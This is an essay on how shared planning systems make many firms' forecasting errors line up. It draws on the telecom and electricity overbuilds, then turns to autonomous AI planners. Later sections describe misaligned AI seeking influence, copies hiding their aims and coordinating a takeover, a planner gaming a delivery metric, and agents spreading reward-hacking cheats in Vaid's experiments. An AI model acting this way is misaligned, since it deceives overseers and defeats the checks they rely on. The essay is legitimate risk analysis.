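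The researchers could set that budget because they knew what customers would buy. In a buildout, the budget would have to come from a forecast, and if the shared planner made that forecast, an overestimate of demand would raise the budget at every firm. Even a budget based on actual demand would mainly prevent panic buying. If customers wanted 100 units, the firms would have a budget for 200, so they could still build for 125.

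## Why a shared planning error may be found late

If the hundred firms start building for 125 units when customers will want only 100, their loss depends on how soon they find out.

### Three years of orders

Suppose the final plants can make 100 units a year and sell all of them, and a new plant takes three years to build. The planner forecasts that demand will grow by 20 percent a year, but it actually grows by 5 percent. At the start of each year, the firms order whatever extra capacity the planner expects customers to need three years later.

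| Start of year | Actual demand | Capacity open | Forecast for three years later | New capacity ordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 173 | 73 |
| 1 | 105 | 100 | 207 | 35 |
| 2 | 110 | 100 | 249 | 41 |
| 3 | 116 | 173 | | |

Sales don't reveal the error until the start of year 3. In year 1, customers would want 120 units if demand grew 20 percent and 105 if it grew 5 percent, but the plants can make only 100, so they sell out either way. When the first new plants open, the industry can make 173 units and customers want 116. By then the firms have ordered 149 units of new capacity. By the start of year 5, when the last of it opens, customers will want only about 28 units more than at the beginning. At 5 percent growth, demand would take almost 19 years from the first order to use all the new capacity.

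Canceling at that point recovers little, because firms have already spent 74 percent of the total cost if they pay for each plant evenly over its three years of construction.

The excess grows faster than the lead time. If plants took one year to build, the firms would have ordered 20 units before the first plant opened, and the excess would be 15 units. With a three-year lead time, the excess is 121 units, about eight times as much.

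Firms do get some earlier signals. In year 1 the waiting list should hold 5 units instead of 20, and prices should rise less than expected. But customers who fear a shortage tend to order more than they need, so a waiting list of 5 can easily look like 20. If the product weren't sold out, a year of sales would show that growth was only 5 percent. But a buildout usually begins because a product is sold out, so the example describes a common situation, though an unfavorable one.

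### Disagreement as a warning

Firms could also learn from one another's forecasts during those three years. If some expected growth of 2 percent and others 30 percent, a manager would see that growth was uncertain and might order less or wait. If every firm forecast 20 percent, the manager would have no such reason to hesitate.

The earlier formulas for correlated errors show how this warning weakens as errors become more correlated. If each firm's error has a typical size of s and any two firms' errors correlate at r, the forecasts typically lie s × √(1 − r) from their average. The table gives this spread and the typical error of the average for twenty firms that each miss by about 10 percentage points.

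| Correlation between firms' errors | Typical spread of forecasts | Typical error of their average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 2.2 |
| 0.3 | 8.4 | 5.8 |
| 0.9 | 3.2 | 9.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 10 |

As forecasters' errors become more alike, their forecasts move closer together and the average forecast becomes less accurate. Forecasts also move closer together when every forecaster becomes more accurate. A manager can't tell which is happening from the forecasts alone and has to compare past forecasts with actual results.

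When a planner gives a range, such as growth of between 5 and 30 percent, the range comes from the same model as the forecast, so it leaves out whatever the model leaves out. The hedge funds of August 2007 had risk models that gave ranges too, and Goldman Sachs's losses fell far outside them. A vendor could argue that an honest range is still a better warning than disagreement among twenty firms, which is a good argument when the planner has seen many similar cases.

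### Orders that look like demand

A buildout also uses its own products. Suppose customers buy 100,000 motors a year and their purchases aren't growing, but the planner forecasts growth of 20 percent. All five stages start to build new plants, which need 15,000 motors a year for pumps, fans and conveyors. Firms that expect growth add another 5,000 motors to their stock. Motor makers then sell 120,000 motors in the first year, as the planner forecast.

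A planner that learns from motor sales would treat this as evidence that its forecast was right, and might raise its forecast for later years. When the firms finish their plants and fill their warehouses, the extra orders stop and sales fall back to 100,000, but the motor makers have built capacity for far more.

Firms with separate planners can make this error too, since any motor maker may mistake a construction boom for lasting demand. Sharing a planner makes the false signal stronger. If only a quarter of the firms had expected growth, they would have bought about 5,000 extra motors instead of 20,000, and sales would have risen by 5 percent. Motor makers that had forecast 20 percent would then have had reason to doubt their forecast.

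A single system that directs all hundred firms has a record of the orders it issued, so its designers could have it subtract them before it estimates demand. Twenty copies of a vendor's software can't do this, because each copy has data only on the orders its own customer receives, not on why they were placed. A single system, the strongest form of sharing, could therefore avoid an error that weaker forms make worse, provided its designers build in the subtraction.

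### Options that nobody tries

Errors about demand eventually become apparent when plants stand idle. But if a planner wrongly rates a building method or a supplier as poor, no firm uses it, so no result ever contradicts the rating. Hedden and Raghavan, who find most objections to algorithmic monoculture weak, think this problem may be the most compelling objection.

Researchers study this problem with multi-armed bandits, which are named after slot machines. In these problems, someone chooses repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs and sees only the payoff of the option chosen. Trying an uncertain option may mean a lower payoff now, but it may also reveal a better choice for later. A greedy chooser always takes the option with the best record so far. If the best option has a few unlucky results at the start, greedy choosers can abandon it and never learn that it was the best.

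In the first simulation, 1,000 people choose in turn between two options, all starting with the same small sample of results. Under monoculture, each person sees every earlier result. Under polyculture, people are in separate groups and see only their own group's results. Hedden and Raghavan count a failure when the combined results at the end make the worse option look better. Monoculture failed more often at every starting sample size they tried, and dividing people into more groups reduced failures further. They also proved that, with enough people, monoculture is more likely to fail whatever the true payoffs are.

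Suppose a new way of winding motors succeeds in 70 percent of trials and the usual way in 50 percent. A planner tries the new way three times and drops it for good if it fails at least twice.

- One planner that runs three trials drops the better method 22 percent of the time, and then no firm uses it.
- Four separate planners that run three trials each all drop it only 0.2 percent of the time. But each of them still has a 22 percent chance of dropping it, so on average 22 percent of firms are left with the worse method unless they learn from the others.
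- One planner that runs all twelve trials drops it about 4 percent of the time, and otherwise every firm benefits.

Separate planners are the most likely to discover the better method, and the planner that pools the trials gets it to the most firms. Hedden and Raghavan found something similar in a second simulation, with 100 candidates and 200 rounds of hiring, where each firm could hire only someone no other firm had taken. This competition forced firms to try candidates they ranked lower, yet separate algorithms still did better than a single algorithm of the same quality. A single algorithm that began with the separate ones' combined information hired much better people than either the separate algorithms or the original single one, and ended with about as much knowledge as the separate ones did.

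A planner can also explore on purpose. Well-known algorithms add a bonus to uncertain options, and Hedden and Raghavan point out that Google, Netflix and LinkedIn show users some results they expect to be slightly worse, to learn from them. Even without such experiments, a few users who ignore the recommendations or like to take risks may provide enough information for everyone.

These replies work better for small decisions than for large ones. A poor film recommendation wastes an evening, and a bad trial order of copper wire wastes a few thousand dollars. A firm that builds a refinery by an unproven method risks its own money, while its competitors learn from the result. Hedden and Raghavan make the same point about cars, arguing that nobody wants to buy one that is probably worse so that later customers can choose better. A buildout also offers few chances to learn. The simulations included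 hundreds of choices, while an industry might choose its refining method a dozen times in a decade.

### Internet traffic in the late 1990s

All of this can happen without AI. In a 1998 report on the digital economy, the US Department of Commerce wrote that "traffic on the Internet has been doubling every 100 days," or growing more than twelvefold a year. The source for that claim was one telephone interview, according to *Words Matter* (2003), a post on the computer security blog TaoSecurity.

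Andrew Odlyzko, a researcher at AT&T Labs, and his colleague Kerry Coffman had looked for measurements. Their October 1998 paper, *The size and growth rate of the internet*, found that traffic was doubling about every year instead of every 100 days. Odlyzko later used simple arithmetic in *Internet growth* to show that the popular claim was impossible. Doubling every three months for six years, starting at the end of 1994, would have increased traffic by a factor of almost 17 million. Half a billion users would each have had to use about 1.5 million bits per second around the clock, when most of them had modems that could send 28,000 bits per second and used them for less than an hour a day.

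The claim had been true for a while in 1995 and 1996, when traffic doubled every three or four months. In early 1997, traffic went back to doubling each year, but executives at UUNet, a large Internet provider that belonged to WorldCom, kept speaking of doubling every 100 days. Odlyzko explained in a 2010 message to network operators that they mostly meant the capacity of their own network. Others took them to mean traffic on the whole Internet. As late as 2000, the head of the network company Level 3 told financial analysts that such growth proved the supply of fiber could not meet demand.

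Many engineers knew the claim was false but did not say so in public. In 2010 Odlyzko asked members of a network operators' mailing list what they had believed at the time, and summarized their replies. People who had joined the industry late or worked for small providers had mostly taken the claim seriously. Veterans at large providers had concluded by the late 1990s that it was false, because they could watch the traffic between networks and had heard from suppliers how much equipment their rivals were buying. Some kept quiet out of loyalty to a small professional group, and some because the claim was useful when they asked their managers for money. At the provider Genuity, senior managers feared that if the company described slower growth, people would think it was losing market share.

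At the end of 2000, AT&T's Internet division was still telling customers that Internet traffic grew tenfold each year. When Odlyzko persuaded its managers that traffic was only doubling, many of them seemed disappointed, although this was good news for them. AT&T's own traffic was growing fourfold, so its market share was doubling each year. But the belief that AT&T was falling behind had helped the division get more money from the company.

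In this episode, orders for new capacity also looked like demand. Equipment was scarce during the traffic surge of 1995 and 1996, so providers added most of the new capacity in 1997 and 1998, after traffic growth had slowed. Odlyzko thinks this surge in capacity made the story of explosive growth more believable. Outsiders had little data to check it against. CAIDA, a research group that measures the Internet, noted that real figures on traffic growth took about five years to appear because providers would not release them.

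The correction came when the money ran out. *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* (Couper, Hejkal and Wolman, 2003) dates the start of the bust to 2000, about three years after traffic growth had slowed and two years after Coffman and Odlyzko published their estimate. At a July 2002 hearing, the chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee said the industry had lost about 480,000 jobs in eighteen months and $2 trillion in stock value (*Financial Turmoil in the Telecommunications Marketplace*, 2006). Odlyzko estimated that companies had spent $150 billion on unnecessary networks in the United States and another $50 billion elsewhere, according to an article in The Economist cited by TaoSecurity. The American Prospect, citing The New York Times, reported that companies worldwide had laid 100 million miles of fiber in two years and were using 5 percent of it.

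The share of fiber in use overstates the waste, because a company that has paid to dig a trench will sensibly lay more fiber than it needs at first. *Excessive(?) Entry of National Telecom Networks, 1990-2001* separates the routes that companies owned from those they swapped or leased from one another. It finds excess entry only through swaps and leases, and concludes that companies did not build too many networks. Couper and colleagues attribute the boom and bust to changes in technology and regulation. Some of the lost stock value had also rested on fraud, since WorldCom alone had faked $3.8 billion in profits and earnings. The traffic claim was one cause among several, and nobody has measured its share.

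### Electricity after 1973

US electricity use grew by 7.1 percent a year from 1960 to 1972 and by 2.6 percent a year from 1973 to 1982, according to *The Uncertain Financial and Economic Future*, a chapter of a nuclear power study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. Most utilities in the early 1970s forecast demand by extending the past trend, without accounting for economic growth or how customers would respond to prices. A utility that extended the 7.1 percent trend from 1973 would have expected demand to rise by 85 percent in nine years, but US use rose by about 26 percent.

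The utilities had to decide early because large power plants took many years to build. Their plans peaked in 1972, when they expected to build 25 percent more capacity in the late 1970s, and 60 percent more in the early 1980s, than they actually built.

The utilities lowered their forecasts slowly. The North American Electric Reliability Council, which they had formed to keep the grid reliable, began publishing their combined ten-year forecasts in 1974. Nelson, Peck and Uhler (1989), in *The NERC Fan in Retrospect and Lessons for the Future*, found that these forecasts were too high and that the utilities had lowered the expected growth rate every year. A chart from NREL, the US renewable energy laboratory, gives that rate as 5.7 percent in the 1977 forecast, 4.0 percent in 1980 and 2.8 percent in 1983. The forecast took about ten years to come close to the 2.6 percent at which demand had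 been growing all along. By the late 1980s the forecast was about 2 percent, but demand then grew faster than that, so the utilities raised the forecast.

If forecasters had adjusted freely to each year's figures, their forecasts should have been too low about as often as too high. A long run of errors in one direction suggests that they kept treating the slowdown as temporary. National Economic Research Associates' *NERC summary load forecasts* offers two explanations. The economy slowed unexpectedly, and the utilities either did not expect high electricity prices to last or underestimated how much those prices would reduce electricity use.

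Between 1972 and 1983 the utilities canceled more than 100 nuclear units, over twice the number of coal units. They had spent almost $10 billion, in 1982 dollars, on 26 canceled sites that had each taken at least $50 million. Many other plants were too far along to cancel. The reserve margin, the amount by which capacity exceeds the highest demand, rose from about 21 percent in 1973 to a peak of about 37 percent, and was still about 33 percent in 1982. According to Hemphill (1984), the industry considered 20 percent normal.

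Weak demand was only part of the reason for the cancellations. The cost of a nuclear plant, after inflation, rose more than fivefold between plants that utilities finished in 1971 and those they planned to finish in the 1980s. *Electric Powerplant Cancellations and Delays* (1980), a report to Congress, also lists trouble with financing, slow regulators, public opposition to nuclear power and shortages of materials and skilled workers. Some of these problems saved utilities money. For example, a utility that could not borrow enough to build an unnecessary plant avoided its cost, even if it had forecast a need for the plant.

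### What the two cases prove

These firms made the same mistake without sharing a planning vendor. The utilities had separate planning departments that extended the same trend by the same method. The telecom companies heard the same claim and had similar reasons to repeat it. If the firms in either industry had each used different software but fed it the same trend or claim, the software would have made little difference. Long delays in recognizing errors are therefore a general problem in industries with long lead times, with or without a shared planner.

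We can't use these cases to estimate how often shared forecasts fail, because the cases are famous for the failure of their forecasts. The utilities' method had worked well for years before 1973, which is partly why they trusted it. We also can't conclude from the cases that one shared planner would have done worse, and the evidence from the two industries points to different answers.

In telecoms, the facts were in the private records of a few large providers. A planning vendor with traffic data from most of the industry could have seen in 1997 that growth had slowed, a year before Coffman and Odlyzko pieced it together from the outside. It might not have told anyone, because a vendor earns more when its customers expand and so could have been as reluctant to speak as the engineers were. Even so, the lack of shared data did more harm here than any lack of diverse software.

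Electricity had become cheaper, after inflation, for twenty years before 1970, so there were almost no examples in any utility's records of customers responding to a long price rise. A planning model trained on those records would probably have extended the trend too, and pooling every utility's data would only have added more records from the same period of falling prices.

Forecasters did eventually disagree. By the early 1980s environmental groups and government researchers were forecasting growth of between zero and 1.5 percent a year, while some industry forecasts still went above 4 percent for the 1990s. The Office of Technology Assessment took this range as a reason for caution, and noted that the utilities had so much spare capacity that they could wait before ordering more plants.

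The utilities had not all reacted alike, even at the start. By the end of September 1974 they had deferred 70 reactors and canceled plans for nine more, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*. Some of these utilities were short of money, but others had seen their markets shrinking, years before the industry's combined forecast reflected the change.

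France offers a rough comparison, because one state-owned company, EDF, planned its nuclear program. Official forecasts from 1968, 1970 and 1973 all put electricity use in 1985 at 400 terawatt-hours, about 32 percent above the actual 303. Global Chance, a French group critical of nuclear power, points out that EDF did not cancel any reactor orders and blames this for an overcapacity that lasted for decades. The forecast was not the only reason to keep building, because France also wanted to replace imported oil. But France had no second utility that could have looked at the same figures in 1974 and stopped building.

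## When the shared planner is an autonomous AI system

The American utilities that deferred or canceled reactors in 1974 could do so because their managers made the decisions themselves and knew how their plans worked. An autonomous planner would place orders without waiting for a manager, and perhaps few people at the firm would still understand its plans in detail.

In his talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gives reasons to expect this. AI systems can learn from far more data about their own field than any person has seen, and they work fast and in large numbers. At present, whoever deploys such a system often has to understand the field quite well, but AI may take over that part too. A manager who can't follow a plan has to judge it by its results, which can take years to appear in a buildout.

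### Wrong aims as well as wrong estimates

A planner that acts on its forecasts can get its estimates wrong, but it also pursues a goal, and the goal it learned in training may differ from what its users want. Suppose a vendor trains its planner to raise the share of motors that arrive by the promised date. Motors usually arrive within six weeks but sometimes take seven. The planner starts to promise eight weeks instead of six, and on-time delivery rises from 90 percent to nearly 100. Customers now have to order two weeks earlier, when they know less about what they will need.

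If all twenty motor makers use copies of this planner, customers can't get a shorter delivery promise from any of them. Comparing the planner's forecasts with the outcomes wouldn't reveal the problem, because the motors arrive on time. A single motor maker with a different planner could expose it by promising delivery in six weeks and taking its rivals' customers.

Researchers call an AI system aligned if it tries to do what the people responsible for it want, and misaligned if it pursues something else. Copies of one model share aims as well as estimates, so if one is misaligned, the others probably are too.

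### Christiano's correlated automation failure

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes two ways misaligned AI could lead to disaster. In the first, which resembles the delivery dates, AI systems across society pursue whatever is easy to measure, such as fewer reported crimes instead of fewer crimes. In the second, a correlated automation failure, many AI systems fail together and people cannot recover.

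Developers train AI systems by keeping whatever performs best. A system that sought influence for itself, meaning control over resources and decisions, would also perform well, because people would then give it more to do. Christiano did not know how often training would produce such systems, but he thought it very plausible that it would by default, since many different goals give a system a reason to seek influence. However, training changes systems gradually, so they might learn roughly the right behavior before any of them is capable enough to perform well as a means to some other goal.

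Businesses and governments come to depend on autonomous AI systems because they are useful. Now and then one fails badly; for example, an automated company might take its customers' money and disappear. People fix such problems as they arise, and if they fix the small ones well, they may never see a medium-sized failure that would persuade them to depend on AI less. Eventually they depend on it so heavily that they could not recover if many systems failed at once.

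Then a shock occurs, such as a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few AI systems respond badly and make it worse. This puts other systems in conditions unlike those in their training, so they start to fail too, and frightened people make further mistakes. Systems that seek influence also lose their reason to behave well, because they now stand to gain more from the collapse than from the existing order.

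Christiano found it hard to see how people could withstand this unless they first made a large and possibly very expensive effort to reduce their dependence. The submarine builder that cut schedule planning to minutes with Ship OS, for example, can go back to manual planning only while it employs people who know how to do it. If a hundred firms had to go back in the same week, they would all need such people at the same time.

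The cascade can happen without any system seeking influence. The portfolio insurers of 1987 made a falling market worse just by following their rules, but people could still reopen the exchanges and change the rules afterward. In Christiano's account, the damage is permanent because the influence-seeking systems remain after the collapse and are too capable to remove. This half of the argument is more speculative, and the essay supports it with reasoning, not data.

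### Objections to Christiano's account

In the discussion below the essay, the AI researcher Richard Ngo questioned why influential systems would want a collapse. He argued that the systems with the most influence would also have the most to lose, so they should police one another. The world might not recover if every national leader launched a coup on the same day, but this is unlikely unless the leaders can coordinate.

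Christiano did not answer this objection, but another commenter, Wei Dai, replied that a system might expect people to take back their influence eventually, and so prefer to act during a crisis. Dai also doubted that the systems would need much coordination, since many military commanders seized power during China's warlord era without any strong agreement. Ngo replied that the outcome depends on whether the systems that would gain from a catastrophe can coordinate while others oppose them. He thought this would be difficult for systems about as powerful as today's companies and fairly easy for systems as powerful as countries.

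Ngo later reread the essay and judged the scenario less likely because he found it too vague. The essay doesn't explain what the failing systems do, or whether they would need to control armies or basic infrastructure before the damage became permanent. In a buildout, a hundred misaligned planners could waste a great deal of money on factories, but it is also unclear how they could stop people from switching them off unless they also ran the power supply or the police.

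Tobias Baumann objected that human organizations already pursue goals that are easy to measure and seek influence, and that others usually keep them in check. He asked why AI would make this worse. Christiano answered that machine learning largely consists of trying many things and doing more of what works, which favors such goals. He agreed that this was not a necessary feature of AI, but described it as the most likely way for things to go wrong.

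Another commenter, John Maxwell, brought up an AI that learned to play a boat-racing game. Its developers had rewarded it for collecting power-ups, and it collected them openly instead of finishing the race. Maxwell asked why the AI hadn't hidden its wrong goal if hiding it was the best strategy. Christiano replied that he worried mostly that training would select for influence-seeking directly, and less that a system would reason its way from an assigned goal to seeking influence. A planner that gives inflated delivery dates is more like the boat-racing AI, and a curious customer could notice the inflated dates.

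Wei Dai also thought that one story could not cover most of the ways AI might cause a disaster, and offered several others. One resembles an industry with a single planner. AI systems could merge more easily than human organizations, so an economy run by AI would gain much more from growing larger. Some countries might forbid such mergers for safety. Others might let one AI run their whole economy to gain a competitive advantage, and it could eventually turn on them. Christiano thought this would make his own scenario worse. He also told commenters that his median expectation was that people would solve alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe.

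### Copies that are all aligned or all misaligned

Ngo's objection depends on the AI systems differing enough to oppose one another. Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, argued in *Homogeneity vs. heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios* (2020) that they probably won't. ("Takeoff" means the period in which AI becomes far more capable.) Training an advanced model costs far more than running copies of it, so most organizations will license one. Those that train their own will probably imitate a method that has already worked, because a failed attempt is expensive. Developers will also use the first advanced systems to help build later ones, which will tend to have similar aims.

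If Hubinger is right, the advanced systems of a given period will be either all aligned or all misaligned, to about the same degree. Suppose that any newly trained model has a 10 percent chance of a harmful aim that its developers missed. If a hundred firms used a hundred separately trained models, about ten would have a harmful planner. At least one almost certainly would, and the other firms could learn from its trouble. If all hundred firms used copies of one model, there would be a 10 percent chance that every firm had a harmful planner and a 90 percent chance that none did. The average is ten harmful planners either way, but if the copied model is harmful, there are no unaffected firms to compare with the harmed ones.

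Hubinger saw both a benefit and a risk in this. Similar systems should find it easy to cooperate, which makes destructive conflicts between AI systems less likely. But misaligned copies hiding their aims could also cooperate, and wait to act until they could all succeed. People might then get no warning, and much would depend on whether the first advanced system was aligned.

Commenters mostly disputed the inference that similar models would have similar aims. One agreed that AI systems would share algorithms but expected firms to adjust them with different data, and thought alignment would depend heavily on those adjustments. Hubinger replied that once a model is general enough to do every task a firm needs, the adjustment only directs it to the right task and doesn't change its aims.

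Later evidence counts against this reply. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, describe experiments in which researchers trained language models on the narrow task of writing insecure code, and the models then behaved badly in many unrelated areas. If a small adjustment can spoil a model's aims, a hundred firms that each adjust their own copy may end up with planners that differ in alignment. But one bad adjustment by the vendor before shipping would spoil every copy.

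A commenter also pointed out that people are built much alike and still fight, and that even identical systems can have opposed interests if each wants something for itself. Hubinger accepted that AI systems would have such preferences. Twenty copies of a planner, each maximizing its own firm's profit, would have the same aim in one sense but would compete for the same supplier. This makes a conspiracy among them less natural, though they could still all inflate their delivery dates.

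The longest argument was about warning signs. The same commenter listed several ways people might discover misaligned AI. A system might be too incompetent to hide its aims, or might try a risky plan because its developers were about to replace it. People might demonstrate the problem in a laboratory, or another AI system might expose it. The commenter thought that similarity between systems made only the last much less likely. Hubinger thought it also gave a system less reason to act early, since a system that expects a successor with similar aims loses less when its developers replace it.

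Part of the disagreement was over what counts as a warning. Hubinger had not included problems that developers catch in the laboratory, and he compared the distinction to the difference between studying reactor meltdowns and having Chernobyl as an example. He did not expect similarity to make laboratory discoveries less likely.

Another commenter defended Hubinger by arguing that AI systems might learn to deceive people and judge their chances of success before they could do serious damage, so their first serious attempt would succeed. The reply was that systems able to deceive could be expected to do so over smaller matters first, as people do, for example by tricking a chief executive into handing over the company's money. An industrial planner would have many chances for small deceptions because it places routine orders every week. A firm that checked a sample of these orders might find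 a dishonest planner before it ordered something as large as a power station. If it did, every other user of that model would have reason to check too.

### When agents copy one another

Errors can reach many AI agents in two ways. In contagion, one agent's mistake spreads to others. With a common cause, each agent makes the same mistake separately because they share a model, an instruction or some data. The two are easy to confuse when looking only at the final result.

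*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) is the largest experimental study of contagion. Reward hacking means cheating to pass an automated check. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them copies of one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent got a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The agent could submit a correct program that failed the test, report the fault, or cheat by writing code that produced the wrong answer the test required, which the instructions forbade.

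Only 7 percent of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, each agent could read a record of the programs its teammates had submitted, with a label showing whether the system had accepted each one. Among agents that saw only honest work, 4 percent cheated, compared with 94 percent of those that saw an accepted cheat, usually after seeing just one.

But a third of the agents in teams cheated in the first round, when the record was empty and they had nobody to copy. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the teams' instructions, which said that the system accepted code that passed the visible tests. When agents working alone received this sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. When Vaid removed it from the teams' instructions, 4 of 68 agents cheated. The first cases of cheating therefore had a common cause, and cheating then spread as agents copied one another.

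Both causes also operated together in Vaid's networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbors. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11 to 30 percent within three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbor cheated 44 percent of the time and the others 2 percent of the time, but some agents cheated before any neighbor had. In a separate test, 14 percent of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, and none did when the record was empty. Shared frustration can evidently produce the same cheat in several places at once.

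Models differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than a GPT model did, so the ranking may depend on the setting. All the tasks were programming problems, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The agents may have copied partly because the record showed them the only code that worked. A planner that reads other planners' successful permit applications or supplier contracts would be in a similar position.

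### Which checks work against which cause

Removing the agents' access to earlier cheats worked well against contagion. Within one conversation, 70 percent of agents cheated again on a new problem after seeing an accepted cheat, compared with 32 percent of agents that started with an empty record. The rate fell to 39 percent when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

Warnings worked if they came early. When agents could see one unlabeled cheat, 61 of 80 cheated. That number fell to 12 after one warning from an honest agent and to 2 after two warnings. But once the record had labeled a cheat as accepted, 82 percent of agents cheated despite a warning. A note that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut the rate from 96 to 68 percent.

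Vaid also had an AI reviewer, running on the same model as the cheating agents, read the submissions. It approved only 1 of 172 cheats. A copy of a model can catch another copy's mistake, at least when the rule is explicit and the violation is visible in the work. A demand forecast that is 25 percent too high breaks no rule, and a reviewer with the same model might well find it reasonable. The reviewer rejected nearly every cheat but did not stop cheating from spreading, since 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing a cheat.

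None of this helps much when every copy makes the mistake separately. Gradient Institute's explainer *Scaling Sameness* suggests treating unanimity among agents in unfamiliar situations as a warning sign, and using different kinds of checks, such as human review, fixed rules or a model with a different training history. A different model only partly solves the problem, because errors also correlate across models from different companies.

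| Check | Against contagion | Against a common cause |
|---|---|---|
| Giving agents a fresh start without the shared record | Strong | None, since each copy makes the error again |
| Warnings from other agents | Strong before the system accepts the error, weak afterward | Weak, since the other copies share the error |
| Testing one copy alone | None | Strong if the test recreates the conditions that cause the error |
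| Review by a person, a fixed rule or a different model | Partial, since agents also copy rejected work | Strong only where the reviewer doesn't share the error |

The easiest way to tell whether agents cheat because of their instructions or their contact with one another is to run the same agents with and without access to each other's work. A vendor that tested one copy of Vaid's main model alone would have found a 7 percent rate of cheating and learned little about how a team would behave. Testing only teams might have led the vendor to blame the agents' contact with one another for cheating that a sentence in the instructions had caused.

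### Safeguards that fail together

Developers usually respond to doubts about any one safety method by using several, so that one catches what another misses. This works only if the methods fail under different conditions. Dung and Mai give the example of ten safeguards that each fail 10 percent of the time. If they fail independently, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If they always fail together, the system is unsafe 10 percent of the time, the same as with one safeguard. Even if they share only a single condition that defeats all ten, and it arises once in a hundred cases, the chance of failure is about 1 percent, a hundred million times higher than if they failed independently.

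Dung and Mai checked seven methods for aligning AI against seven conditions that might make them fail. The three methods that developers can most cheaply apply to current models are training on people's ratings of a model's answers, training on another AI's ratings, and having a weaker supervisor train a stronger model. All three are vulnerable to the same five conditions. For example, they may fail if a model learns early in training to hide its aims, or if judging an answer is about as hard as producing it, as with a long-range demand forecast.

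Some combinations looked better, such as AI debate with representation engineering. In debate, two systems argue opposite sides before a judge, which might expose a model that hides its aims. Representation engineering changes a model's internal activity directly and doesn't depend on anyone judging its answers. Together they would cover almost all of the seven conditions, although nobody has shown that debate works in a leading model. These comparisons are Dung and Mai's own judgments, which they call exploratory and did not test experimentally.

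A vendor's safeguards would also be the same at every customer. If a planner passed all its tests and then behaved differently in a market unlike any in its training, the safeguards would fail at a hundred firms at once. Dung and Mai found that all but one of the seven methods are vulnerable to this kind of failure. The exception is Scientist AI, a proposal for systems that explain and predict but do not act on goals of their own. Dung and Mai expect such systems to be less capable than ordinary ones for the foreseeable future, so firms would have a strong incentive to choose something else. If an industry did adopt one, its planner would have no goals of its own, but every copy would still make the same wrong estimates.

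## Ways to keep errors from lining up, and what they cost

Some safeguards change how firms respond to a plan. A vendor can show its customers how much capacity each supplier has left, firms can react to events at different thresholds, and budgets can limit firms' orders. These measures reduce crowding and panic, but they don't correct a wrong forecast of demand or a wrong estimate of component yield. Protecting an industry from those errors requires making them smaller, making them differ from firm to firm, or leaving room to recover.

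### Combining forecasts

An ensemble combines several models' forecasts into one, usually by averaging them. Suppose one model forecasts demand of 120, another forecasts 90, and customers want 100. The squared errors are 400 and 100, which average 250. The ensemble forecasts 105, so its squared error is only 25. The difference of 225 is the spread of the two forecasts, measured as their average squared distance from 105. Aitchison and colleagues explain that the squared error of an average always equals the average squared error of its members minus their spread. Averaging therefore never does worse than the typical member, and it helps more when the members disagree more. It can still do worse than the best member, as it would here if the second model had forecast exactly 100 and the ensemble 110.

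Hedden and Raghavan simulated firms hiring from 1,000 candidates, whose true quality had a standard deviation of 1, to compare three ways of estimating that quality. In the first, all the firms shared a single estimate of each candidate, with a random error of 0.5. In the second, each firm had its own estimate, with its own error of the same size. In the third, all the firms shared the average of those separate estimates. Firms hired the best candidates with this ensemble, nearly as good ones with separate algorithms, and the worst with the single algorithm. The separate firms had as much information among them as the ensemble did, but each firm used only its own part when hiring.

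A shared planner could therefore match or beat separate planners if it combined what the separate firms would have known. But the simulated errors were independent, which makes averaging look more effective than it would be in practice. Averaging across twenty firms shrinks an error of 0.5 to 0.11 if the errors are independent, but only to 0.39 if they correlate at 0.6, as the errors of different AI models often do.

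Separate information also costs money. Hedden and Raghavan imagine one employer giving applicants a personality test and another reading their social media, while a central designer doesn't think it worthwhile to collect both. In a buildout, each motor maker would have to keep measuring its own yields and talking to its own customers, which is much of the work it hoped a shared planner would save.

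*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, points out that an ensemble benefits most from a member that makes different mistakes, even if that member is less accurate. As a hypothetical example, suppose a planner typically misses demand by 10 percent. Averaging it with an equally good planner whose errors correlate with its own at 0.9 lowers the error only to 9.7 percent. Combining it with a weaker forecaster that typically misses by 15 percent but makes independent errors lowers it to 8.3 percent, if the planner gets about 70 percent of the weight. If the weaker forecaster's errors correlated with the planner's at 0.6, even the best combination would still miss by almost 10 percent.

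The cheapest ensemble averages repeated runs of one model, and it gains the least. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), averaging ten runs of GPT-5.1 lowered the average squared error of its probability forecasts by 6.6 percent. The error that arises when a model's probabilities for an event and its opposite don't add up to 100 percent fell by 76 percent. A planner that averaged its own runs would give steadier and more coherent answers, which a manager could easily mistake for much more accurate ones.

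Giving the copies different instructions helps a little more. Begin and colleagues told ten copies of one model to take different roles, such as a skeptic or a subject expert. The correlation between their errors fell from 0.60 to 0.44, which raised the effective number of independent forecasters from about 1.6 to 2.1, without lowering accuracy. Making some copies choose their words more randomly reduced the correlation about as much but lowered accuracy by roughly 4 points. The survey also describes research in which forecasters given different evidence avoided herding and revised their views more than forecasters with the same evidence.

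Someone also has to decide how much weight each forecast gets. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, combining the best human expert with the best AI model gave predictions that had a 0.67 correlation with the results, lower than the model achieved alone. Peng and colleagues got better results from pairs of weaker models by learning the weights from past forecasts, and they still found good pairs among cheap and open-weight models. But they had more than 1,000 questions in each comparison, and an industry that forecasts demand once a year would need centuries to collect that many.

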